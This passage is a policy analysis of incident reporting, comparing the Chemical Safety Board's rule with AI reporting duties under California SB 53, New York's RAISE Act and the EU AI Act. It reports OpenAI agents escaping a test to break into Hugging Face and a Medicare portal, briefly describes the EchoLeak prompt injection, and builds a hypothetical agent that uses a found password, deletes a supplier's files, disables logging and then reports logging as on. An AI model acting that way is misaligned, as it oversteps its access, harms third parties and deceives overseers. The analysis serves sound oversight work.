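The company includes the amount released, the number of people killed and seriously injured, and evacuation details only if it knows them. The form has no field for the cause. The company can correct its report without penalty for 30 days, and for another 60 if it explains the delay. The Board expected about 200 reports a year, each taking 15 minutes, and estimated that filing them would cost companies a total of $1,860 a year.

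The proposal set a four-hour reporting deadline. Twenty-four commenters objected, and some asked for as many as 72 hours. The Board rejected a deadline that long because it wants investigators on site within about a day. Emergency crews turn valves and move equipment, and a plant's control system may overwrite its data after 24 to 48 hours. The Board chose eight hours, which matched the deadline OSHA already set for reporting deaths at work.

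Companies also disputed the definition of a serious injury. The draft used a broad definition from OSHA's injury records, and industry groups predicted thousands of reports a year. The American Forest and Paper Association cited 17,000 cases in 2018 in which workers lost time after exposure to harmful substances. The Board replied that those figures did not show whether an accidental release was the cause, and that its own earlier use of broader criteria had never identified thousands of accidents. It still narrowed the definition to hospital admissions, which also matched the rule to the data behind its estimate of 200.

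### Why the Board kept it narrow

Some commenters wanted enough detail on every accident to build a comprehensive database. The Board's first response was legal. It interpreted its power to require reports as serving only its investigations, and argued that Congress uses explicit language when it wants an agency to analyse trends, as it did for vehicle defects.

This is less convincing than it looks, because in 2009 the Board had read the same law and expected a rule to help with trends. That year it also considered a threshold that would capture "substantial near miss situations", but in 2020 it concluded that it had no authority to require a report unless an accident caused a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage. It acknowledged that a large release of hydrofluoric acid that by luck hurt nobody would go unreported.

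The practical reasons for keeping the form short are better. Each extra field takes time to fill in, and a form that is too long defeats the purpose of reporting quickly. The Board can also do without the detail at first, because its investigators can demand it later.

Air Alliance pointed out in reply that existing OSHA and EPA rules already require many plants to investigate their own accidents and write up the results, but no federal agency collects those reports in one place. It asked the Board to require plants to submit them. The Board declined because the reports would not be ready in time to help it decide whether to send a team. That is true, but reports that arrive months later are still useful for finding patterns in causes. The Board was rejecting the goal of a national picture of accidents along with this specific proposal, probably because it had few people to work on such a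 picture.

### What the reports can be used for

The Board expected 200 reports a year, based on its own log. Between January 2009 and July 2019, staff recorded 1,923 accidents with a death or a hospital admission, an average of 183 a year. The annual count ranged from 113 in 2017 to 291 in 2012. Much of the information came from news reports on the first day, and staff could verify only a limited number of cases.

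Comparing this with the other counts shows how much depends on the definition and the source.

| What was in the count | Period | Number per year |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents in the 600K report | 1987–1996 | about 60,000 |
| Incidents in the 600K report with a death or injury | 1987–1996 | about 970 |
| Calls to the National Response Center about releases of all kinds | around 2019 | about 30,000 |
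| Incidents in the Board's screening log | around 2009 | more than 1,000 |
| Accidents in the Board's log with a death or hospital admission | 2009–2019 | 183 |

Someone giving a speech could cite any of these figures as the number of chemical accidents in a year, though the highest is about 330 times the lowest.

A drop in the yearly number of reports under the 2020 rule could mean fewer accidents, or more companies that have never heard of the rule. In the Board's log, 57% of the types of business appeared only once in a decade, so many companies that owe a report will never have dealt with the Board before. For the rule's first year, the Board did not refer violations to the EPA unless a company knowingly failed to report.

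The Board still monitors the news, so it can check compliance by comparing the accidents it finds there with the reports it receives, and contact companies that have not reported. An earlier comparison helped justify the rule. The Board had National Response Center reports for only 13% of the accidents in its log, and in 61% of those cases it had heard from the media first. This method cannot find accidents that neither the company nor the media reports.

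The American Chemistry Council asked the Board to analyse whether the reporting rule would speed up its response enough to justify the cost. The Board agreed that this would be useful but said it would have to wait until the rule was in force. The gain is probably small for the largest disasters. When a tank at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, collapsed on 26 May 2026 and killed 11 people, the Board opened an inquiry within a day, according to Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board*, but it would have learned of the collapse from the news. A report matters more when a leak puts one worker in hospital and no newspaper covers it.

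The Board also promised to publish the basic facts from these reports at least once a year. It refused to post them immediately, arguing that first accounts are often wrong.

### The Board's position in 2026

The Board may not survive to use the reports. It has fewer than 50 employees and a budget of about $14 million. Its website lists two members, and Common Dreams' *'Profits Over Safety'* reported that Representative Marie Gluesenkamp Perez counted three vacancies in May 2026. The White House proposed giving the Board no money for the second year in a row. KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026) reported that in June a House committee considered cutting the Board's budget to about $8.2 million and then approved $14 million for fiscal 2027. Both houses still had to approve the funding, and the President had to sign it into law.

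The White House argues that the Board duplicates the EPA and OSHA. Jordan Barab, a former OSHA official, told WTOP News that those agencies mainly look for broken rules, whereas the Board looks for causes that no rule covers, such as fatigue or poor maintenance. That answers the charge of duplication, but it does not show that the Board has made accidents rarer. The Board has issued more than 1,000 safety recommendations, many of which companies and state regulators adopted. In the terms the GAO used in 1998, these are outputs. The Board withdrew the baseline that might have revealed a result. A good baseline could have shown whether there was any improvement, but it would not have proved that the Board caused it.

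### Alerts and statistics

The 2020 rule is well designed for the decision it serves. It requires a few facts quickly, allows guesses and leaves the cause to people with the power to investigate it. For a reliable count, companies would instead have to report the cause weeks later, after looking into it, and every agency would have to give the same accident the same ID number to avoid double counting. Staff would have to check entries and follow up on missing information, and somebody would have to measure exposure, meaning how much activity could lead to an accident. The 600K report ranked California first, with 100,000 incidents, but a high count could reflect dangerous conditions, a lot of industry or conscientious reporting.

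California's form for AI incidents is about as short as the Board's, but the same reasons don't justify it. The Board accepts brief reports because they arrive within hours and investigators can gather the rest. Cal OES doesn't get reports that quickly and has no investigators to follow up, yet it must compile its yearly statistical summary from forms better suited to raising alerts.

Collecting incident data would be easier for frontier AI than for chemicals, because far fewer companies are involved. The Board's rule could apply to almost any business that handles chemicals, including some 76,000 car repair firms and 25,000 fitness centres. The dozen or so frontier developers could all answer a detailed questionnaire every quarter, so there would be no need to sample companies or merge five databases. Checking the answers would be harder, because a failure inside a developer is much less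 likely than an explosion to be reported in the local news.

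## Which incidents to report, how fast and in what form

The Chemical Safety Board could define reportable incidents briefly because a plant manager can recognise a death, a hospital admission or a million dollars of damage within hours. Legislators writing rules for frontier AI had to describe events that almost nobody had seen. California and the European Union chose different reporting criteria, and two intrusions by OpenAI's agents in mid-2026 tested them.

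### What counts in California and New York

SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
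- A frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

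Every category except deception therefore requires harm that has already happened, and the amount of harm required is uneven. If a developer loses control of a model that is running a warehouse robot, and the robot breaks a worker's arm, the developer must report it. If an agent escapes control and destroys $900 million of a bank's data without hurting anyone, the developer seems not to have to report it. Because the definition contains a dollar figure, a regulator would find it hard to defend counting smaller harms from the kind of event that could have been catastrophic, and California evidently did not count them after the Hugging Face break-in.

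Deception is the only category that covers a warning sign, and it excludes an agent that escapes without deceiving anyone. If a coding agent switches off the software that logs its actions and then reports that logging is running normally, the developer still has to decide whether this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Two companies could reasonably decide differently about the same behaviour. The exemption for tests makes sense, since without it a developer would have to file a report whenever its own testers succeeded in eliciting deception. It doesn't cover an agent that deceives its developer during a test of something else.

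New York's legislators first wrote a different trigger for the RAISE Act, tied to the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or to $1 billion in damage. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the final version instead adopts California's term and definition. A developer can therefore classify an event once for both states, but New York's law has the same gaps as California's.

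### What counts in the European Union

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

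The list covers only harms that have happened, and it omits deception and loss of control. But its thresholds are much lower than California's, and it includes harm caused indirectly, through another person's decision. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a system that misreads a medical image and leads a doctor to the wrong treatment. The test is whether the harm would have occurred without the malfunction.

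Article 73 of the Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, to report serious incidents to national authorities. A provider is the company that develops a system or model and puts it on the market. The Commission's draft narrows the definition of a serious incident. A breach of fundamental rights is reportable only if it interferes significantly with those rights on a large scale, as when a recruitment system excludes candidates by ethnicity. Damage to property must leave it unfit for its intended use and exceed 5% of the purchase price. A disruption of infrastructure must be irreversible, as when patient records or financial transactions are permanently lost. An attack that takes a power company offline for a week would not qualify as an infrastructure disruption if engineers then restored everything.

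These limits address a real concern because, as the Commission explains, authorities would otherwise receive a stream of reports that need no action. But they also create some inconsistencies. For example, the Commission lists a single loan wrongly refused because of an AI credit score as an indirect harm, although on its own reading of the rights clause only a pattern of such refusals would be reportable.

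Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets a separate duty for general-purpose models, but the Act's definition of a serious incident fits them badly because it refers only to AI systems. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is the main document filling this gap. It is a voluntary code that providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. According to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the code sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, so it seems to make a serious breach reportable in itself. A provider could reply that a voluntary code cannot widen the Act's definition, and that a breach counts only if it also causes one of the harms the Act lists.

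Comparing the same events side by side makes the differences easiest to see. The EU column assumes that Article 73 already applies, though in practice it does not yet.

| Event | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A system that ranks emergency calls misjudges one, and the delay puts the caller in intensive care | Not reportable, unless a developer lost control of a frontier model | Reportable |
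| An agent destroys $900 million of data, nobody hurt | Probably not reportable | Reportable if the data is unusable |
| An agent deceives its developer to switch off monitoring, no harm | Reportable if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Not reportable |
| Thieves copy a frontier model's weights, no harm yet | Not reportable | Probably reportable under the code |
| An agent leaves its test and breaks into another company, with no lasting damage | Not reportable, unless it also deceived its developer in the required way | Arguably reportable under the code |

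A developer that filed every report required in both places would still leave out some events an oversight body would want to know about, such as an agent that escapes and is caught at the last moment.

### When the clock starts

| Rule | Deadline | Counted from |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, imminent danger | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Discovery that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
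| SB 53, ordinary report | 15 days | Discovery of the incident |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | Learning of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in it (wording of the 2025 bill) |
| EU Article 73 | 2 days for irreversible infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement; 10 days for a death; 15 days otherwise | The provider's awareness |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other listed harms | The provider's awareness |

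A "widespread infringement" is one that harms the collective interests of people in several EU countries. Under the code, the provider follows its first report with updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then submits a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, treats the 72-hour deadline as one of the notable differences between New York's law and California's. But the event that starts the clock can matter more than the length of the deadline. In a hypothetical case on 2 March 2027, when both states' laws will be in force, a developer's internal agent is told to clear out old test data. It finds a password in a shared file, logs in to a supplier's storage account and deletes files there. The logging software on the agent's machine stops partway through, but the agent's written summary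 lists logging as on throughout.

An automated monitor raises an alert on 4 March, and nobody reads it. The supplier complains on 9 March. The next day an engineer traces the deletions to the agent, and on 24 March the company's lawyers conclude that the missing logs amount to deception under the law.

| Possible start | Date | 72 hours end | 15 days end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acts | 2 March | 5 March | 17 March |
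| The monitor raises an alert | 4 March | 7 March | 19 March |
| An engineer confirms the agent was responsible | 10 March | 13 March | 25 March |
| Lawyers decide that the event meets the definition | 24 March | 27 March | 8 April |

The choice of start date moves each deadline by 22 days, while the two states' deadlines are only 12 days apart when counted from the same date. A 72-hour period that starts only after the lawyers' review ends later than a 15-day period that starts when the engineer finds traces of the agent's activity. SB 53 does not define "discovering", so the company could argue that it discovered the incident on 24 March, and a prosecutor could argue for 10 March. The New York bill's wording about reasonable belief makes the later date much harder to defend.

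No rule in the table starts the reporting clock at the event itself, and it would be unfair to punish a company for not reporting what it didn't know. But a clock that starts at discovery gives a company no reason to detect incidents sooner. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. They suggest that companies set targets for their average time to detection and escalate, for example to an outside audit, when they miss them. The code addresses part of the problem by giving companies more ways to learn of incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), its signatories must follow media reports, research papers and incident databases, and must let users and third parties report incidents to them.

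California's 24-hour rule also has a gap. It covers only critical safety incidents, and most kinds of those require that someone has already been hurt. If an agent is about to hurt someone for the first time, the rule may not apply yet. A sensible developer would call the police anyway, but the section does not require it to.

A very short deadline also forces a company to report before it can know whether it has to. Nobody can be sure within two days that a disruption to a power grid is irreversible. The Commission says the provider should send an initial report when this is unclear, and Article 73 allows that report to be incomplete.

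Another rule in Article 73 can make the real deadline shorter than the stated one. A provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has told the authorities. The Commission lists software updates, configuration changes and altered log files as possible examples. If an AI agent were running outside the company's control, an engineer would want to patch the system at once, but the company would have to notify the authority first, perhaps within the hour.

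### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. Its text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, keeps the reporting deadlines in Article 73 but postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Until then, Article 73 in practice binds no one. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, also gives those two dates as the start of the reporting duty. The Commission had originally told providers to expect it in August 2026.

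The Omnibus also changed who will receive some of the reports. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office alone now supervises systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's own developer, and systems within the very largest online platforms and search engines. Incident reports on high-risk systems of these kinds will go to the AI Office by Article 73's deadlines, and the office must promptly pass the relevant information to a national authority. Exceptions include critical infrastructure and AI in regulated products.

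For a frontier developer that sells its own products, this means the same office receives reports on the model and many of the reports on the product. The office will be able to do more than Cal OES can with a first report that has little detail. For the systems under its exclusive supervision, it can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff, and order a company to keep data. It may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, but these include fines, so this limit protects companies less than the one on reports to CISA.

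None of this affects the duty on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. That duty has applied since August 2025, so it is the only one of the two EU duties that could have covered the incidents of 2026.

### Hugging Face and the Medicare portal

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and compromised Hugging Face. The event did not fall under SB 53's harm-based categories of reportable incident, which require death, injury or enormous damage, even though most people would call it a loss of control and the law's definition of catastrophic risk lists autonomous cyberattacks. The only remaining category was deception, and escaping from a test does not necessarily involve deceiving anyone. Whether the incident was reportable would therefore depend on whether the agents hid their activity from OpenAI, whether the test was designed to elicit that, and whether the behaviour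 showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

Pho reported at the time that California had concluded the event fell below the threshold, so on the state's reading OpenAI did not have to report it to Cal OES. SB 53 provides for voluntary reports only on less powerful models, not on frontier incidents that fall just short of the definition. If OpenAI told the office anyway, the public could not find out through a records request, because incident reports are exempt. New York's act was not yet in force.

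The European position is less clear because a serious breach may not count if it caused none of the harms listed in the Act. If it does count, a provider following the code would have had five days to report it to the AI Office. Act legal reads the code's duties as covering a model's whole lifecycle, so on that reading they would apply even though the agents were still being tested.

In June, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare data portal. The Australian government was told only in September, between two and four months later. California's test gives the same result here as for Hugging Face, unless the agent deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. Even a full report to California might not have helped Australia, because SB 53 does not include foreign governments among the bodies to which Cal OES may pass reports. Australia's privacy law requires the organisation that holds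 the records to notify people of a data breach. Here that organisation was on the government's side, so the duty did not fall on OpenAI, which could have alerted it.

*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (*Information Age*, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, November 2026) reported that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and that the government was considering tougher rules for AI. If both judgements are right, a reporting rule triggered by harm would miss unacceptable incidents like this one, however short its deadline.

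In both incidents, the operator of the system that the agent entered most urgently needed to know, but SB 53 and the EU deadlines require developers to tell public authorities rather than the victim. A duty to notify the operator of any system that a company's agent enters without permission would have covered both cases without anyone having to measure the harm first. But developers would need to know whose system it was, which may not be obvious from the agent's logs.

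### Comparing the forms

IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* reports that New York asks for the same four items as California: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and any link to internal use. A developer could truthfully provide all four without identifying the model, the victim, the date of discovery or the cause.

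The EU has two forms. The draft for high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), has separate fields for the dates when the incident happened, when the provider detected it and when the provider realised it had to report it. An authority can therefore tell whether a provider was slow to notice the incident or slow to decide that it was reportable. The form also has boxes for the kind of report and the date of the next one, and it lets a provider close a case by explaining why the event turned out not to be reportable.

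In other respects it is a product-safety form. It has fields for a serial number, a lot number and a firmware version, and in one place it uses the word "manufacturer" where the AI Act uses "provider". Its only count of people harmed is an estimate of the "users affected". That would leave out victims such as Hugging Face, which was not a user of the agents that broke into it.

The Commission published the other form, for general-purpose models, on 4 November 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes its fields as matching the code. Providers must supply nine items:

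- the start and end dates;
- the harm and the victims;
- the chain of events;
- the model;
- the evidence of its involvement;
- the company's response;
- what the company recommends the authorities do;
- a root-cause analysis, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed;
- any connected patterns, such as data on near misses.

Only the first seven items belong in the initial report. The item on recommendations is unusual and useful because the developer often knows best whether other companies share the weakness. The last item is the only one in any of these legal regimes that covers near misses, and only when they are connected to an incident that is already reportable. Act legal also points out that the form has no field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, although the schedule depends on that distinction.

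The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published 29 criteria in 2025 as a common framework for reporting AI incidents. Sidhu and colleagues compare them with the Commission's draft and find that the OECD's criteria are stronger on the setting in which a system was working, including its autonomy and whether several systems interacted. The OECD's criteria also distinguish direct causes from contributing factors, offer categories such as overreliance, deliberate misuse and human error, and include children, trade unions and businesses among the affected groups. This breadth suits an organisation that wants to compare incidents across countries and industries, but a report on an escaped agent would leave much of the framework blank.

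Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposed that compulsory incident reports cover the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, including whether it can be undone, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the surrounding circumstances. The technical data would include system cards and model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and its test results. Dixon and Frase want developers to report every incident and near miss, however small. The best argument for this breadth is that harms that look trivial one at a time can add up. The drawback is that the receiving office must read all the reports, and DIGIT has only begun to hire.

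*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) is the only one of the proposals that starts from agents. It sorts the causes of an incident into three groups. System factors are choices in the agent's design and training, contextual factors are conditions such as the task and the available tools, and cognitive errors are the agent's failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly. The paper then identifies the information an investigator would need to tell these causes apart, and separates what goes in the report from what the developer keeps for later.

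| | Put in the report | Keep, and hand over on request |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted extracts that bear on the incident | Complete inputs and outputs, including the model's reasoning traces (the working it writes out before acting), with timestamps |
| System | Exact model and system version, non-sensitive settings, links to public documents | Training details, test results and a log of changes between versions |
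| Tools | What each tool is, its version, what it lets the agent do, and what access it needs | What the agent did with it, how the agent got access, errors, and the state of the tool before and after |

The division protects private data, since a full log may contain users' messages, and it keeps the report readable. But how an agent got access seems to be on the wrong side of it. An oversight body would want to know in the first week whether the agent used a password it had been given, found one or created its own account, because that is the difference between a misconfiguration and a break-in.

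Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need for the second column with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal a user's private information. The public notices described the attack, but nobody outside Microsoft could tell from them whether the assistant had failed to recognise the instructions as hostile or had recognised them and complied anyway, and these two failures need different fixes.

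The second column is of little use if the developer has already deleted the records. In 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a breach of its usage policies. Some approved business customers could arrange for it to store nothing. Internal agents may be under different rules, but a government that learns of an incident two months or more after it happened, as Australia did, could easily find that a 30-day log is gone.

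### Staged reports, tick-boxes and free text

Staged reporting gives an oversight body a fast report first and an accurate one later. The developer reports what it knows, sends updates, and finally explains the cause. If it files only one report, a short deadline leaves the oversight body with uncorrected guesses, while a long one delays the report until it is too late to warn anyone. SB 53 adopts staged reporting only in part, because it makes amended reports optional. DIGIT could write a rule that requires the later stages.

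Staged reporting also creates work for the recipient, which has to give each incident an ID so that later reports attach to the right one, and chase companies that never send a second report. It also requires a definition of when an incident ends. Sidhu and colleagues note that the "end date" could be when the company fixed the system, when the harm stopped, or when somebody repaired the damage. Their template uses the date when the system returned to normal. If an AI system deletes a database, that date could be weeks before the victim recovers. The definition matters for deadlines too, because the EU code's 60-day limit for the final report depends on when the incident is resolved.

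The next choice is between tick-boxes and free text. Tick-boxes make reports easier to compare and make it harder to omit something unnoticed. A company lawyer can write a short, plain statement that never mentions monitoring, but a box for "the agent disabled or evaded monitoring: yes, no, unknown" requires an answer. However, tick-boxes go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues note that a list of AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Their own template has the same problem. Its options for a system's intended use include facial recognition, hiring and medical diagnosis, but a frontier developer's internal coding agent would fall under "other".

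Free text can describe failures that nobody anticipated, which matter most with frontier models, but it is nearly useless for counting. A form can reasonably use boxes for facts that a developer either has or lacks, such as the model version, the dates and whether the agent left its test environment, and free text for how the failure happened. Boxes are a poor fit for causes in the first report, because a reporter who has to tick one in the first few days will tick the likeliest, and that guess may end up in the statistics. The "presumed first event" in the 600K report was mostly a guess of this kind.

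Sidhu and colleagues offer, as a starting point, a template that handles uncertainty more simply than any of the official forms. The reporter marks each date and damage estimate as known, estimated or unknown. "Unknown" is then a legitimate answer that the office can follow up, and an early guess is less likely to embarrass the company later.

### The same incident on day 3 and day 60

The form below applies those labels to the invented case of the agent that deleted a supplier's files and adds some of the fields that Ezell and colleagues propose. The count of days starts on 10 March, when the engineer traced the deletions to the agent, so day 3 is 13 March and day 60 is 9 May.

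| Field | Day 3 | Day 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 March (estimated) | 28 February (known): an earlier login read files without deleting any |
| First detected | 9 March, by the supplier (known) | 4 March, by an automated monitor whose alert nobody read (known) |
| Agent stopped | 10 March (known) | 10 March (known) |
| Model and version | Known | Known |
| Internal use | Yes (known) | Yes (known) |
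| Organisations affected | One supplier (known); others unknown | Two suppliers (known) |
| Damage | About 1,400 files deleted (estimated); injuries none (known) | 1,386 files deleted, 1,310 restored, 76 lost (known) |
| How the agent got access | A password in a shared file (estimated) | An engineer's password, valid for 11 accounts (known) |
| Tools | Command line and file storage (known) | The same, with the commands it ran (known) |
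| Did the agent disable monitoring? | Logging stopped for 40 minutes; the agent probably stopped it (estimated) | The agent stopped it (known); why, unknown |
| Cause | Unknown | No list of permitted accounts in the instructions; a live password in a shared file; alerts went to an unstaffed queue (known) |
| Similar events | Unknown | Three uses of found passwords since 8 February, when the surviving logs begin (known); earlier ones unknown |

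The day 3 column has many estimates and two wrong dates, but it contains what an emergency office needs: who is affected, whether the agent is still running, and whether the same password might work elsewhere. Waiting for the day 60 column would have left the other supplier uninformed for two months. By day 3, the automated alert had already been unread for nine days, but neither the company nor an oversight body would have known this without the later report.

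The cause and the similar events appear only on day 60, and they are probably the two most valuable entries for an office that wants to prevent the next incident. Under SB 53, a developer could stop at day 3 and leave out most of the column. The 30-day logs limit the search for similar events, so a developer that kept its logs longer would have had more to report and might well look worse as a result.

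One entry is still unresolved on day 60, and the legal duty depends on it. The records show that the agent stopped the logging software and then listed it as on. Suppose its reasoning trace mentions freeing disk space but not hiding anything. Ezell and colleagues caution that such traces do not always reflect the reasoning that produced an action, so the trace is not enough to establish whether this was deception or a clumsy clean-up followed by a careless summary. The company's lawyers decided on 24 March that it was deception, but other lawyers with the same logs could have decided that there was nothing to report.

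## Counting incidents: databases, rates and missing reports

If lawyers can read the same logs and file either one report or none, the yearly total depends partly on their judgment. California's first official total is due in January 2027. More AI use, better monitoring or a more conscientious company would raise the total, but many readers will take a higher number to mean more danger.

### What goes into a count

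The number of reports that an oversight body can expect is the product of four quantities:

expected reports = exposure × true rate × detection rate × share reported

The true rate is the number of incidents per unit of exposure, such as an hour of agent work. The detection rate is the share of incidents that the developer notices, and the share reported is the fraction of noticed incidents that it reports. Only the true rate measures how dangerous the activity is, but a raw count also depends on the total exposure, the detection rate and the share reported.

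Take two invented developers over the same year, and assume that each reports everything it detects.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports filed | 10 | 2 |
| Agent-hours | 10 million | 5 million |
| Reports per million agent-hours | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 10% |
| Estimated true rate per million agent-hours | 1.1 | 4.0 |

B's estimated true incident rate is 3.6 times A's, even though A files 2.5 times as many reports per agent-hour. A notices nine in ten of its incidents, so its 10 reports imply about 11 incidents. B notices one in ten, so its two reports imply about 20, in half the agent-hours.

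Two reports are thin evidence, though. With a count that small, the usual 95% range for B's true rate is about 0.5 to 14 per million hours, while A's rate is probably between 0.5 and 2. If the two companies were equally dangerous, B would still file two or more of the 12 reports about 13% of the time. An office with these figures would have good reason to inspect B's monitoring, but it couldn't yet say that B was more dangerous. B's estimated true rate also depends heavily on its detection rate. If B actually notices 20% of its incidents, the estimate halves to 2.0.

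If B then repairs its monitoring so that it notices 90% of incidents, and nothing else changes, it should file about 18 reports over the next 5 million hours, nine times as many as before. A regulator that ranked companies by raw counts would penalize B for the repair.

A developer can estimate its detection rate by staging incidents, because the incidents it noticed don't show how many it missed. If testers make 50 unauthorised logins and the company's monitors and staff flag 45, the detection rate for that kind of event is about 90%. This figure is probably optimistic, because a staged login is likely to be easier to spot than an agent that has switched off its own logging.

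### When nobody reports anything

Correcting for detection leaves a count of zero unchanged, since zero divided by 10% is still zero. Statisticians instead use the "rule of three", which says that if no incident occurred in n units of exposure, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. At a rate of r per unit, the chance of seeing no incidents in n units is about e^(−rn), which falls to about 5% when r × n reaches 3. Any higher rate would have produced at least one incident more than 95% of the time.

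A third developer, C, reports no incidents in 2 million agent-hours. Its true rate could still be as high as 1.5 per million hours, above the estimate for A. If C notices only 30% of incidents, its data are equivalent to 600,000 fully monitored hours, and the upper limit rises to 5 per million.

Road safety researchers have long worked with this limit. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would need to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as American drivers. The answer was 275 million miles, which is 3 divided by the human rate at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

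The rule assumes that each unit of exposure is a separate chance for something to go wrong, which is doubtful for AI agents. A thousand copies of one model share the same flaws, so they may all behave well until they all meet the same unusual situation. Hours of editing documents without an incident are also weak evidence of how an agent will behave in its first hour with access to a company's live database. A developer that releases a new model, or gives the old one new permissions, should probably reset n to zero.

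The rule also requires knowing n, but California's form doesn't ask for agent-hours. If the state's first summary reports no incidents, legislators won't be able to calculate how reassuring that is.

### The public databases

Several projects outside government count AI incidents without relying on developers to report them. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public. The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository does the same with a wider scope. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects news stories automatically. MIT's AI Incident Tracker classifies the incidents in the AI Incident Database and adds none of its own.

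| Database | Where entries come from | What gets in | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions, mostly news articles, which human editors check | Alleged harms and near harms in which an AI system is implicated | 1,460 incidents (2026) |
| AIAAIC | Public submissions, reviewed before publication | Incidents and controversies, including job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing | 1,009 incidents and 411 issues (September 2024) |
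| OECD monitor | Clusters of news stories, which a language model sorts | Incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (2026) |

The figures for AIAAIC come from *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared the two submission-based databases as of May 2024, when AIAAIC held 905 entries and the AI Incident Database held 657. Both accept reports from anyone and review them before publication, so the difference is probably due in part to AIAAIC's wider scope.

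The AI Incident Database is modeled on aviation's shared accident records. Its founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), notes that aviation accidents happen in a well-defined setting, whereas people can apply AI to anything, so the database has to accept unforeseen kinds of failure. This makes it good at collecting strange new cases, but no single measure of exposure would fit everything in it.

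*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six filters between a harm and a database entry. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, and record it. The record has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If each filter let through 70% of cases, about 12% would reach the database. In practice the share varies enormously. A shocking chatbot reply that an American user posts online will probably get through. A credit-scoring model's penalty for certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country probably won't, because no single victim can afford to pursue it and no journalist writes it up.

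The interests of a few people also affect the totals. Of the 5,866 submissions the AI Incident Database had received, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. In *AI Incident Roundup*, a regular review on the database's own blog, Atherton (2026) counted 108 new entries for the three months to January 2026. Atherton's next roundup counted 109 and mentioned concentrated searches of Balkan news for cases the database had missed. The count then rose 36% to 148 for May to July.

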